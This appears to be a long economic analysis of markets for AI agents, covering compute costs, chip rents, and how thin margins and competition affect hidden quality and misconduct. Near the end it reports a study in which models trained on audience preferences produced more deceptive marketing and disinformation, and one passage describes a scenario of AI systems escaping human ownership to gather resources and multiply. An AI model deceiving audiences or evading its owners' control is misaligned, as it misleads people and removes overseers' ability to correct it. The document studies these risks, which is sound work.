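The second term matters in trades that use few copies. If training costs $10 million and a million copies each work 1,000 hours, training adds one cent an hour. With only a thousand copies, it adds $10 an hour. The earnings of agents that do very common work should therefore come closest to the cost of computing.

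### Wages and the price of computing

Korinek and Stiglitz use a model in which machines and people are perfect substitutes. Output is F(K, H + M), where H is human labour, M is machine labour and K is everything used alongside them, such as buildings or land. Adding machine labour lowers wages and raises the return to K, and the existing workers lose exactly as much as the owners of K gain.

The outcome depends on whether anyone can make more K. Suppose output is the square root of K times total labour, and both start at 100.

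| | Output | Wage per worker | Income of the owners of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human workers, K = 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 300 machine workers join, K = 100 | 200 | 0.25 | 100 |
| K then grows to 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 |

If K is factories, investors build more of them and the wage recovers, but if K is land, the economy stays in the second row. The owners of such scarce factors then "absorb all the rents", as Korinek and Stiglitz put it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) similarly describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, and finds that scarce inputs nobody can reproduce may worsen the fall in wages. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes the opposite extreme, an economy in which people can reproduce every input, so no fixed factor limits output.

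Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, ties wages to computing most directly. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work if given enough computing power and that the supply of computing grows without limit. In the long run a worker earns at most:

wage = A × C

The most a worker can earn is the amount of computing needed to replicate their most demanding task, multiplied by the value of what one more unit of computing produces. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 3 chip-hours worth $2 each, that person can earn up to $6 an hour. If a chip-hour's value rises to $5, the limit rises to $15. People who compete with agents can therefore earn more when computing is expensive.

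The first of Malthus's equations also does not hold in Restrepo's model. All the kinds of work essential for growth expand together, so output eventually rises in proportion to computing, and each extra chip-hour adds the same amount however many are already in use. Work still earns only the value of the computing that could do it, but that value stops falling. Labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero because computing grows while the number of people stays fixed.

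Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn more than before AI. A small group of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If markets are efficient, setting up the zone can't raise total output, so the group must be earning at least its old wages outside it. The proof fails if production also needs something finite such as land, because the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which makes this problem smaller but doesn't make the proof valid.

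*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes how soon this would happen. Physical tasks that people find easy, like walking and handling objects, may need far more computing than mathematics does. If some essential physical work stays too expensive to automate, people will keep doing it and keep a meaningful share of income. This argument applies much more to plumbers than to sellers of legal research or software repair.

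### A market for agent-hours

These models describe whole economies, but a simple market is more useful for a single trade. In this market, when N agents are running, the last hour of work sells for 10 − N/1,000 dollars. This is Malthus's harvest equation with dollars in place of grain. Computing costs $2 per agent-hour, including an ordinary return for whoever owns the chips, and the operator has no other costs.

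Operators add agents as long as an agent-hour earns more than $2, so entry stops at 8,000 agents. If there are only enough chips for 5,000, each agent-hour earns $5. Renting a chip for $4 an hour would still be profitable, so operators bid the rental up to $5. Chip owners then collect $3 an hour more than the $2 they need, and operators are no better off than they would be without the shortage.

The table also includes a case where a single operator controls the only agent that can do the work, and one where operators have signed leases for too many chips. "Customers' gain" is the difference between the most customers would have paid and what they do pay.

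| Per hour | Agents | Price | Operators keep | Chip owners' rent | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful chips, free entry | 8,000 | $2 | $0 | $0 | $32,000 |
| Chips for only 5,000 agents | 5,000 | $5 | $0 | $15,000 | $12,500 |
| One operator controls copying | 4,000 | $6 | $16,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Operators have leased 9,000 chips at $2 | 9,000 | $1 | −$9,000 | $0 | $40,500 |

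The operator in the third row stops at 4,000 agents because an extra copy would reduce the others' total earnings by more than it earned itself. Hanson also foresaw this, and suggested that families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make.

An operator earns more than an ordinary return here only if it owns something scarce. That could be the agent itself, as in the third row, or a lease it signed at $2 before the rental price rose to $5.

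### Chips compared with land

The supply of computing is growing very fast, unlike the fixed supply of land in Malthus's argument. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in the quarter to October 2026, up 110% in a year. A shortage of chips should be temporary, because a rent of $3 an hour encourages companies to build more.

It can still last for years if demand grows as fast as supply, as it did for most of 2026. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive and finance chief, told investors on 17 November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Yet she said customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, a design several years old, at up to twice the original price, and rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026)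 reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October.

A higher rent on an old chip is a very clear sign of scarcity, because the chip has not improved and its owner needs little beyond electricity and upkeep to keep it running. Kress was speaking for a company that profits from the belief that chips are scarce, and "up to twice" describes the most extreme renewals, but Nebius's new prices also suggest scarcity.

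Token prices can fall while chip rents rise if each chip produces more tokens. If a host's token price falls 60% and its chip rent rises 60%, it must sell four times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same ratio of revenue to rent. The two changes Kress described cover different periods, so hosts may not have faced this combination, but the example shows how efficiency gains can go to chip owners and customers rather than hosts.

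Chip rents in late 2026 are at least of the same order as the $2 in the example. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual deals on the H100, a Hopper chip, in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. But one chip can serve many agents at once, so running an ordinary agent for an hour should cost much less than renting a chip for an hour.

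By the end of November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" over the preceding weeks. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November the B300 fell to $10.85 an hour while the B200 rose to $9.52, and the older H100 and H200 rose too. A few weeks of prices aren't enough to show whether the economic rent is disappearing. If it is, the market is moving from the second row of the table towards the first, and customers will gain more than operators.

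The scarcity may also move to another input. When asked how Nvidia allocates chips, Kress pointed to land, electricity and buildings, and estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre with annual revenue near $50 billion could gain more than $10 billion by opening a quarter earlier. Anyone who controls a site with a working power connection can charge for the time it saves. Memory makers probably have some bargaining power too, since Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of long-term memory orders. Power and land are harder to multiply than chips, and in the long run they may be AI's closest equivalent to Malthus's fixed land.

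### Growing demand

The example assumes that each extra agent lowers the price. This is realistic for any one trade, since a company has a limited number of invoices to sort, for instance. But overall demand for agents has grown rapidly. Kress said that OpenRouter was processing 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier, and 3.5 times as many as three months earlier.

Kress credited lower prices for the growth. That can't be the main reason if Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the price elasticity, just above one, is roughly right. At an elasticity of one, prices would have to fall about 97% for use to grow 35-fold. Better models and the spread of agents must account for much of the rest. Newer models also use more tokens per task, so customers didn't get 35 times as much work done. OpenRouter may also have won business from other marketplaces.

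Growth in demand doesn't protect operators' margins, whatever its cause. If demand in the example doubles, and the price becomes 10 − N ÷ 2,000, entry continues until 16,000 agents earn $2 each. If there are still only 5,000 chips, each agent-hour earns $7.50 and the chip owners take the extra $2.50. Operators gain from growing demand only until rivals respond. A company that moves quickly can benefit from that delay, but k is large, so the delay is unlikely to last.

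### Agents that rivals cannot copy

"Free copying" usually means that an operator can copy its own agent for nothing. The argument that this drives earnings down to the cost of computing works only if rivals can copy the agent too. They can when two hosts run the same open-weight model, but not when an operator has private training data or a developer keeps its model closed.

When only the owner can make copies, cheap copying can raise profits. The best human lawyer in a city can serve only a few dozen clients, which leaves work for the second-best, but the best software lawyer can serve everybody. If its work is worth $1 an hour more than that of rival agents selling for $2, its owner can charge $2.99, take the whole market of 8,000 agent-hours and keep nearly $8,000 an hour. The advantage disappears when a rival catches up, which has often taken only months in model development.

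Small trades may keep a single supplier for longer. Suppose it costs $5 million to train an agent for one country's customs rules. A second operator could spend the same amount, but the first would then cut its price to the cost of computing, and the newcomer would never recover its money. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the first company to innovate can keep a monopoly in this way because everyone can foresee the price war. The last term in Hanson's wage formula covers this case. The first operator is less protected if the newcomer's agent is somewhat different, because some customers will prefer it even after the price cut.

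Free copying should push earnings down towards the cost of computing where many suppliers offer nearly the same agent, as in routine translation or simple customer service. It may raise earnings further above that cost where one supplier is clearly ahead or the market is too small to support two.

### Operators can stop

Operators start a present-day AI agent when they expect to profit and stop it when they don't. By contrast, Malthus's farmers have children, who die when grain runs out, and Hanson's uploads decide for themselves whether to be copied. Present-day agents also have no income of their own, and the $2 in the example goes to the owner of the chip.

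If an agent-hour earns $1.90, operators who can stop paying for their chips avoid a loss by switching off some agents, and the price recovers. But operators may have promised to pay for the chips whether they use them or not. Those in the last row of the table keep their agents running at a loss of $1 an hour each, because they would lose the full $2 by leaving the chip idle. Earnings can stay below the cost of computing until the leases expire or demand catches up.

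Large companies have taken on this kind of risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These contracts are valuable while short-term capacity costs much more than contracted capacity, as Anthropic says it did in the third quarter. If rents fell a long way, they would leave Anthropic paying above the market price. A smaller operator that pays per token avoids this risk because its supplier carries it.

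Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which the second Malthusian equation applies almost literally to software. In that future, AI systems have escaped human ownership and collect resources for themselves, which they use to make more AI systems. They bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford as many children as they would like, and the human population declines. One remedy Korinek and Stiglitz discuss is to forbid people to sell their original share of such resources. But people own and run today's agents, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect that owners could keep control, for instance by threatening to switch the machines off, as long as the machines aren't too much more intelligent than they are.

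### Zero profit and subsistence

A company with zero economic profit is usually in much better shape than a farmer at subsistence, who has nothing left to give up. If an operator's owners have invested $10 million and could earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk, the operator has zero economic profit when its accounts show a profit of $1 million a year. It pays its programmers the going rate, and its owners have no reason to move their money.

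That $1 million is also the most it could spend on costs its competitors don't bear. Its owners might give up that money for a while out of conviction or in the hope of a better future, but an investor who only wants a return would leave.

In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan restated Hanson's conclusion that people keep living well above subsistence, while intelligent machines vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep running. Wages fall for everyone, but people can live on what they own. This helps only those who own something, and in 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify into shares and property before wages fell.

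### Who gains when operators do not

In the example, customers gain the most when chips are plentiful. They get $32,000 an hour of benefit, as the first row of the table shows, because the operators make no profit. When chips are scarce, customers get less than half as much and the chip owners take $15,000. The remaining $4,500 is lost because 3,000 agents that customers would have paid for never run.

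In Hanson's account, lenders and shareholders gain, since someone has to finance the copies and the copies' earnings repay the loans. In Restrepo's, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing. To spread this income more widely, Restrepo mentions paying a universal income out of these gains, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

Taxing the rent is attractive because it need not reduce output. If a government took $2 of the $3 rent in the second row, chip owners would still prefer renting out their chips to leaving them idle. The rental would stay at $5 and the same 5,000 agents would run. For this reason, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a tax on truly fixed resources could compensate people who lose work to machines. Such a tax works less well for chips, because investors who expected it would build fewer of them. A government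 would have to tax the windfall on existing chips without discouraging new ones, and Korinek and Stiglitz admit that telling the two apart is difficult in practice.

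## How thin margins affect quality that buyers cannot see

When an operator stops checking its agent's work, its costs fall immediately, but its clients may not notice for months, if ever. Thin margins make hidden quality harder to sustain, mainly because a seller with little future profit has little to lose if buyers catch it cheating. Better detection can deter cheating just as a bigger margin does, though, and some of the worst cheating on record happened in businesses with comfortable margins.

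### Why careful sellers may disappear

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how good used cars can vanish from a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars withdraw.

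In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold, even though each one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose that the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between nothing and $2,000, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 to their owners on average, and so $750 to a buyer, who won't pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price.

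Unlike the owner of a used car, an operator can choose the quality of what it sells. In the worked example of an agent's task, computing cost $1.60, and automatic checks and human review added 18 cents. Suppose clients would pay up to $2.50 for a checked task and $1.70 for an unchecked one, but can't tell them apart. If half of all operators run the checks, a client will pay up to $2.10 for a task from an unknown operator. At that price, an operator without checks earns 50 cents and an operator with checks earns 32 cents, so some operators drop them. Once fewer than one in ten run the checks, clients will no longer pay the $1.78 that a checked task costs, and the careful operators lose money. Clients then don't get checks that cost 18 cents, even though they would pay 80 cents more for them. Price competition would drive out the careful operators even sooner, because their rivals can charge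 as little as $1.60.

Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it prevents, and he describes several ways that markets limit the damage. A guarantee moves the risk of bad quality to the seller. A licence shows that a doctor or lawyer has met some standard. Fin charges only for resolved complaints, which is a partial guarantee, although a complaint still counts as resolved if the customer gives up after a wrong answer.

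A brand name lets buyers retaliate, since they can stop buying from a company that disappoints them. But this threat works only if the company would lose more if they left than it would gain by cheating.

### The price that keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a seller must stand to lose before it will keep its promises about quality. They assumed that courts can't enforce those promises and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, so only the fear of losing customers keeps quality up.

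A simple version of their argument has a seller that completes the same number of tasks every period. It uses five symbols:

- p is the price of a task.
- c<sub>H</sub> is the cost of a high-quality task.
- c<sub>L</sub> is the cost of a low-quality task that looks the same to the buyer.
- r is the interest rate per period.
- q is the probability that buyers discover the cheating in the period when it happens. If they do, they all leave for good.

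A seller that cuts quality for one period saves c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub> on each task. If it stays honest, it earns p − c<sub>H</sub> on each task in every future period. That stream of income is worth (p − c<sub>H</sub>) ÷ r today, just as a bond that pays $5 a year for ever is worth $100 when interest is 5%. The cheat loses the whole stream with probability q, so the seller stays honest only if:

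c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub> ≤ q × (p − c<sub>H</sub>) ÷ r

Multiplying both sides by r ÷ q and adding c<sub>H</sub> gives the lowest price at which honesty pays:

p ≥ c<sub>H</sub> + r × (c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>L</sub>) ÷ q

Klein and Leffler assume that all buyers learn of any cheating by the next period, so q is 1. They note that the price has to be higher if buyers communicate less well, and a q below 1 is a simple way to include this.

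In the worked example, c<sub>L</sub> is $1.60 and c<sub>H</sub> is $1.78. If interest is 5% per period, the honest price depends on detection as follows:

| Chance of detection per period | Margin needed above $1.78 | Lowest honest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 cents | $2.23 |
| 5% | 18 cents | $1.96 |
| 20% | 4.5 cents | about $1.83 |
| 100% | 0.9 cents | about $1.79 |

If cheating is detected ten times as often, the margin needed to keep an operator honest falls to a tenth. At the example's original price of $2.00, the operator has 22 cents left after paying for computing and checks, so it stays honest if the chance of detection is at least 4.1%. At $1.85, it has only 7 cents left, and the chance would have to be about 13%.

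The length of a period matters a lot. If interest is 5% a year and buyers have a 2% chance of noticing each year, cheating goes unnoticed for about 50 years on average. A 2% chance each month is about 21% a year, which is close to the third row of the table.

Buyers are also more likely to detect skipped checks when they share information. Suppose that skipping a check causes one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. A client that buys 1,000 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of seeing such a failure, and may attribute it to bad luck. If 100 such clients share their records, they will almost certainly find several failures. A large operator is therefore easier to catch than a small one, as long as its clients share what they see.

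A legal minimum standard can lower the honest price because it reduces how much an operator can save by cheating. If regulators could make every operator run the automatic checks, which cost 8 cents, a cheating operator could save only the 10 cents that human review costs. With a 2% chance of detection, the honest price would fall from $2.23 to $2.03.

### Honest sellers in a competitive market

A margin of 45 cents would normally attract new sellers, who would undercut the existing ones until the margin disappeared. Klein and Leffler argue that it can last because sensible buyers refuse to pay less than the honest price, below which a seller earns more by cheating. If that price is $2.23, these buyers would not trust a newcomer that offers checked work for $1.90.

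Newcomers compete by spending money instead. They pay for things they couldn't resell, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop, until the margin only just repays the expense. An operator that sells a million tasks a year at a 45-cent margin makes $450,000 a year, enough to repay $9 million of such spending at 5% interest. After that spending, the operator earns only an ordinary return for its owners, but it loses a $9 million asset if its customers leave, so the asset works like collateral on a loan.

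Sellers earning zero economic profit can therefore still do careful work. The important gap is between the price and the costs a seller could recover by closing down. An operator that rents its model by the token and its machines by the hour could close tomorrow and lose very little. One that has spent heavily on training its own model would lose more, unless it could sell the model.

This protection is weaker when buyers don't know what honest work costs. When model prices fall as fast as they did in 2026, a client who sees a very cheap agent can't tell whether the operator has dropped its checks or switched to a cheaper model.

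The seller must also expect to stay in business. If everyone knows when it will close, it will cheat in its last period, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and won't pay for quality in that period. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the present.

An uncertain end is less destructive but still raises the honest price. Suppose an operator has a one-in-five chance each year of losing its market to a better product, however well it behaves. This has the same effect as raising the interest rate from 5% to about 31% a year. With a 20% chance of detection, the honest price rises from $1.83 to $2.06. Leading models have often lost their place within months, so one in five may be too low for an operator whose advantage depends on its model. Growth in demand has the opposite effect,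 because a growing seller has more future business to lose.

### Whether markets remove firms that give up profit

Some owners would pay for safety even if no customer noticed. Whether their firms survive depends on how strongly competition drives out firms that give up profit.

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their managers intended. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, comparing competition to natural selection. He argued that firms that don't behave as if they were maximising profit lose resources and can survive only with outside money. On this view, an operator that spends more on safety than its customers reward won't last. Blume and Easley support Friedman for markets where firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. They find that, under reasonable conditions, only profit-maximisers survive in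 these markets in the long run.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion for firms whose earnings depend partly on luck. In their model, an owner decides how much risk to take and how much to pay out to investors. To maximise the value of those payments, an owner builds up a reserve to a certain size and pays out everything above it, because further savings would earn too little inside the firm. But a limited reserve can't cover every run of losses. If a fatal run of losses has a 2% chance each year, the firm has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and about a 1 in 24,000 chance of lasting 500. A firm that keeps adding to its reserve may survive for ever. Eventually, practically all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profit.

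Such a firm still has to attract investors. It can do so if its business could earn more than the going rate of return, because it can then give up some of that potential profit and still pay investors what they would get elsewhere.

This is a good reply to Friedman, but it doesn't help a careful operator much. The firms that survive in the model hoard cash, and safety spending that customers don't reward would shrink a firm's reserve and make it more likely to fail. Firms can also give up profit for worse reasons than safety. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximising rivals by giving up some of its own profit in a way that hurts them more, as in a price war.

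In the model, an owner with an unusually good business has some freedom to run it differently, but loses that freedom when margins are thin.

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) explains this effect by assuming that owners value ethical conduct but buy less of it when they are poorer, as they do with most things. Suppose an operator charges $2.00 and would have a 40-cent margin without checks, but its owner spends 18 cents of that on them. Rivals drop their checks and cut the price to $1.82. If the owner matches that price, the margin is 22 cents without checks and 4 cents with them. An owner who would spend 45% of the margin on checks for ethical reasons might not spend 82%.

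Shleifer applies the argument to examples such as child labour, bribery and misleading company accounts. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its import tariffs can undercut its competitors, and neither the firm nor the official has any reason to report the bribe. Honest competitors then have to bribe officials too or lose business. Protests work best against companies that can afford to meet their demands. Campaigners may persuade Nike, which earns extra money from its name, to stop using child labour, but they have far less influence over a small subcontractor that would go bankrupt if it paid adult wages.

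Even so, Shleifer expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because competition makes societies wealthier, and wealthier societies pay more for ethical behaviour. That could take decades, so it won't help an operator deciding this year whether to keep its reviewers.

Other economists doubt that competition has such a general effect. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) finds that intense competition doesn't crowd out ethics among suppliers who judge an action by its consequences. It may still lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers, which would include a company founded to be safer than its rivals. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms specialise when new competitors enter, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. Lying to a bereaved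 customer would probably provoke such a response, but reading 2% of an agent's transcripts instead of 10% probably wouldn't.

### Competition also punishes failure

Customers can punish a bad seller only if they can switch to another one. Pacific Gas and Electric's customers could hardly do so after the San Bruno explosion, because they depended on the company's pipes. In the formula, q should therefore reflect both the chance that buyers notice poor quality and the chance that they can leave. Competition raises q but lowers the margin p − c<sub>H</sub>.

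At 5% interest, the operator in the example stays honest if its margin multiplied by q, the chance that it loses its customers if it cheats, is at least 0.9 cents. A monopolist that earns $1.22 on each task but has a q of only 0.5% cheats, because the product is 0.61 cents. With a few competitors, the margin might fall to 10 cents and q might rise to 20%, which gives 2 cents, so the operator stays honest. If more competitors then push the margin down to 2 cents while q stays at 20%, the product falls to 0.4 cents and the operator cheats. In this example, quality is better with some competition than with none or a great deal.

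Some evidence suggests that competition punishes misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which companies that behaved badly later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only when they faced competitive pressure. Companies under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. But an injured worker usually knows about the injury, so this finding is only weak evidence about failures that nobody notices.

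### Airlines and banks

Airline passengers want safety but can't inspect the maintenance. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher rates of accidents and lesser incidents, particularly at the smaller carriers. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument if smaller airlines have less valuable reputations to lose. But the finding is a correlation, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents.

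BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study, by a researcher named Madsen, of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their targets. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target, an accident became 7% less likely. Managers who are close to a target may cut small corners to reach it, perhaps without realising it. If so, an operator that just misses its quarterly target could be more of a worry than one losing money heavily, at least while investors are willing to cover the losses.

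Both studies compare accident rates that are already low. When an agent deletes a client's files, the customer suffers the harm and usually finds out, as in an airline accident, so market pressure should deter this kind of failure more easily than any other.

Some of the people exposed to a bank's risks have little reason to watch for them. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley argued that American banks had once been cautious because a bank that failed lost its charter, or licence to operate, which was valuable when the law limited competition. As competition grew, charters lost value and banks had less reason to be careful. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid lower interest rates to large depositors who were not fully insured, which suggests that those depositors thought them safer.

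Charter value plays the same role in Keeley's argument as future profit does in Klein and Leffler's. Ordinary depositors didn't check banks' risk-taking because the government insured their money. An operator with few assets whose agent could do enormous damage is in a similar position to those banks. If the damage exceeds what the operator is worth, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest.

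### When customers want lower standards

In Akerlof's model, buyers want good quality but can't recognise it. The opposite problem arises when customers want the seller to break the rules and the harm falls on someone else.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this. It covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, but stations could still compete by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year.

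Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more nearby competitor led stations to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The estimate was slightly larger after Bennett and colleagues controlled for neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage.

The researchers couldn't observe fraud directly, but several comparisons point to it. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Drivers of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch stations when competitors were nearby, and competition had no clear effect on their cars' test results. New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as other stations.

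The comparison between older and newer cars is the most useful one for AI, because a slightly stricter test for newer cars almost eliminated the effect of competition. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made it harder to pass them by erasing faults. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

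Stations passed dirty cars to keep the drivers as repair customers. Repair work typically had a gross margin of 50%, so thin margins weren't the cause. Competition can therefore lower standards in a profitable business if customers prefer the lower standard.

Some users of AI agents are like the driver of a polluting car. A user who wants help with something dangerous will prefer an agent that doesn't refuse, and other people may be harmed as a result. Informing these users better would make matters worse, because they would find the permissive agent sooner. The formula for the honest price works only if customers leave when they discover low quality.

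Carmakers have faced similar pressure. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition, measured partly by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose from, to more cheating on emissions tests. The study used emissions measured on the road, where Volkswagen's devices for recognising laboratory tests couldn't hide them.

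The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Moody's and S&P dominated credit ratings until Fitch gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P then rose, matched the market's pricing of risk less closely and became worse at predicting default.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that Fitch caused the decline. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports the reverse for government debt, where competition made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings. Governments are few and closely watched, so an inflated rating may be easier to spot.

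The example of credit ratings is more relevant to companies that test agents for a fee than to ordinary agents. A tester paid by the operator it is judging has the same reason to be lenient that a rating agency has. A customer-service agent doesn't have this conflict of interest with the retailer that pays for it, although it may have one with the retailer's customers.

### Experiments on people

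In field studies, the effect of competition is hard to separate from other differences between markets. Experiments can randomly assign people to compete, but the result may depend on how researchers set up the competition. In one well-known experiment, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results.

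Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments, about 400 to each. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. Those in the competitive version earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival, and the researchers compared the reports with the true scores. In another, people worked on a task and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 people at the task won £10.

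On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. If you compared a random person who had competed with one who had not, the competitor would behave better about 48% of the time instead of 50%. The true effect varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect, so a single experiment could easily have shown the opposite effect. In the half of the designs that other teams rated most highly, the average effect wasn't clearly different from zero.

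These experiments are only a rough guide to AI operators. The stakes were small, and most participants would never deal with each other again, so they had no reputation to protect. The results are most relevant to employees who decide how much checking an agent needs, and suggest that competing has little direct effect on their morals. No participant could grow or go out of business, so the experiments can't show what happens when careless companies take customers from careful ones. That shift can make a market less careful even if nobody changes their behaviour.

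## What users and business customers reward

Whether careless operators take customers from careful ones depends on what customers like and what they find out. Consumers tend to prefer AI that agrees with them, and they dislike refusals. Businesses have more reason to want careful agents because they pay for mistakes, but there is little evidence on how much extra they will spend. Governments can press developers to remove limits. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model than its developer would accept, and penalised the developer for refusing.

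### Models trained to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training a model on its audience's choices. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone give up things they value.

The experiment used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. It wrote two versions of each text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them 20 times, each time playing a person with a different biography.

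El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. GPT-4o then compared new messages with their source material and flagged harmful content.

The table gives the share of messages flagged. "Extra wins" are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model, listed first for rejection fine-tuning and then for text feedback.

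| Flagged content | Model | Extra wins | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
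| Elections: populism | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

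Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The clearest example is Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation almost tripled as the posts became more popular. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more customers.

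The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. Nobody bought anything, so the increase in "sales" is an increase in wins. The election figures mix the two models as well as the two methods.

That 14.0% rise is also fragile, because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches. In that run, GPT-4o flagged unusually few of the untrained model's pitches. In the other two, it flagged 2.54% of pitches from both the untrained and the trained model.

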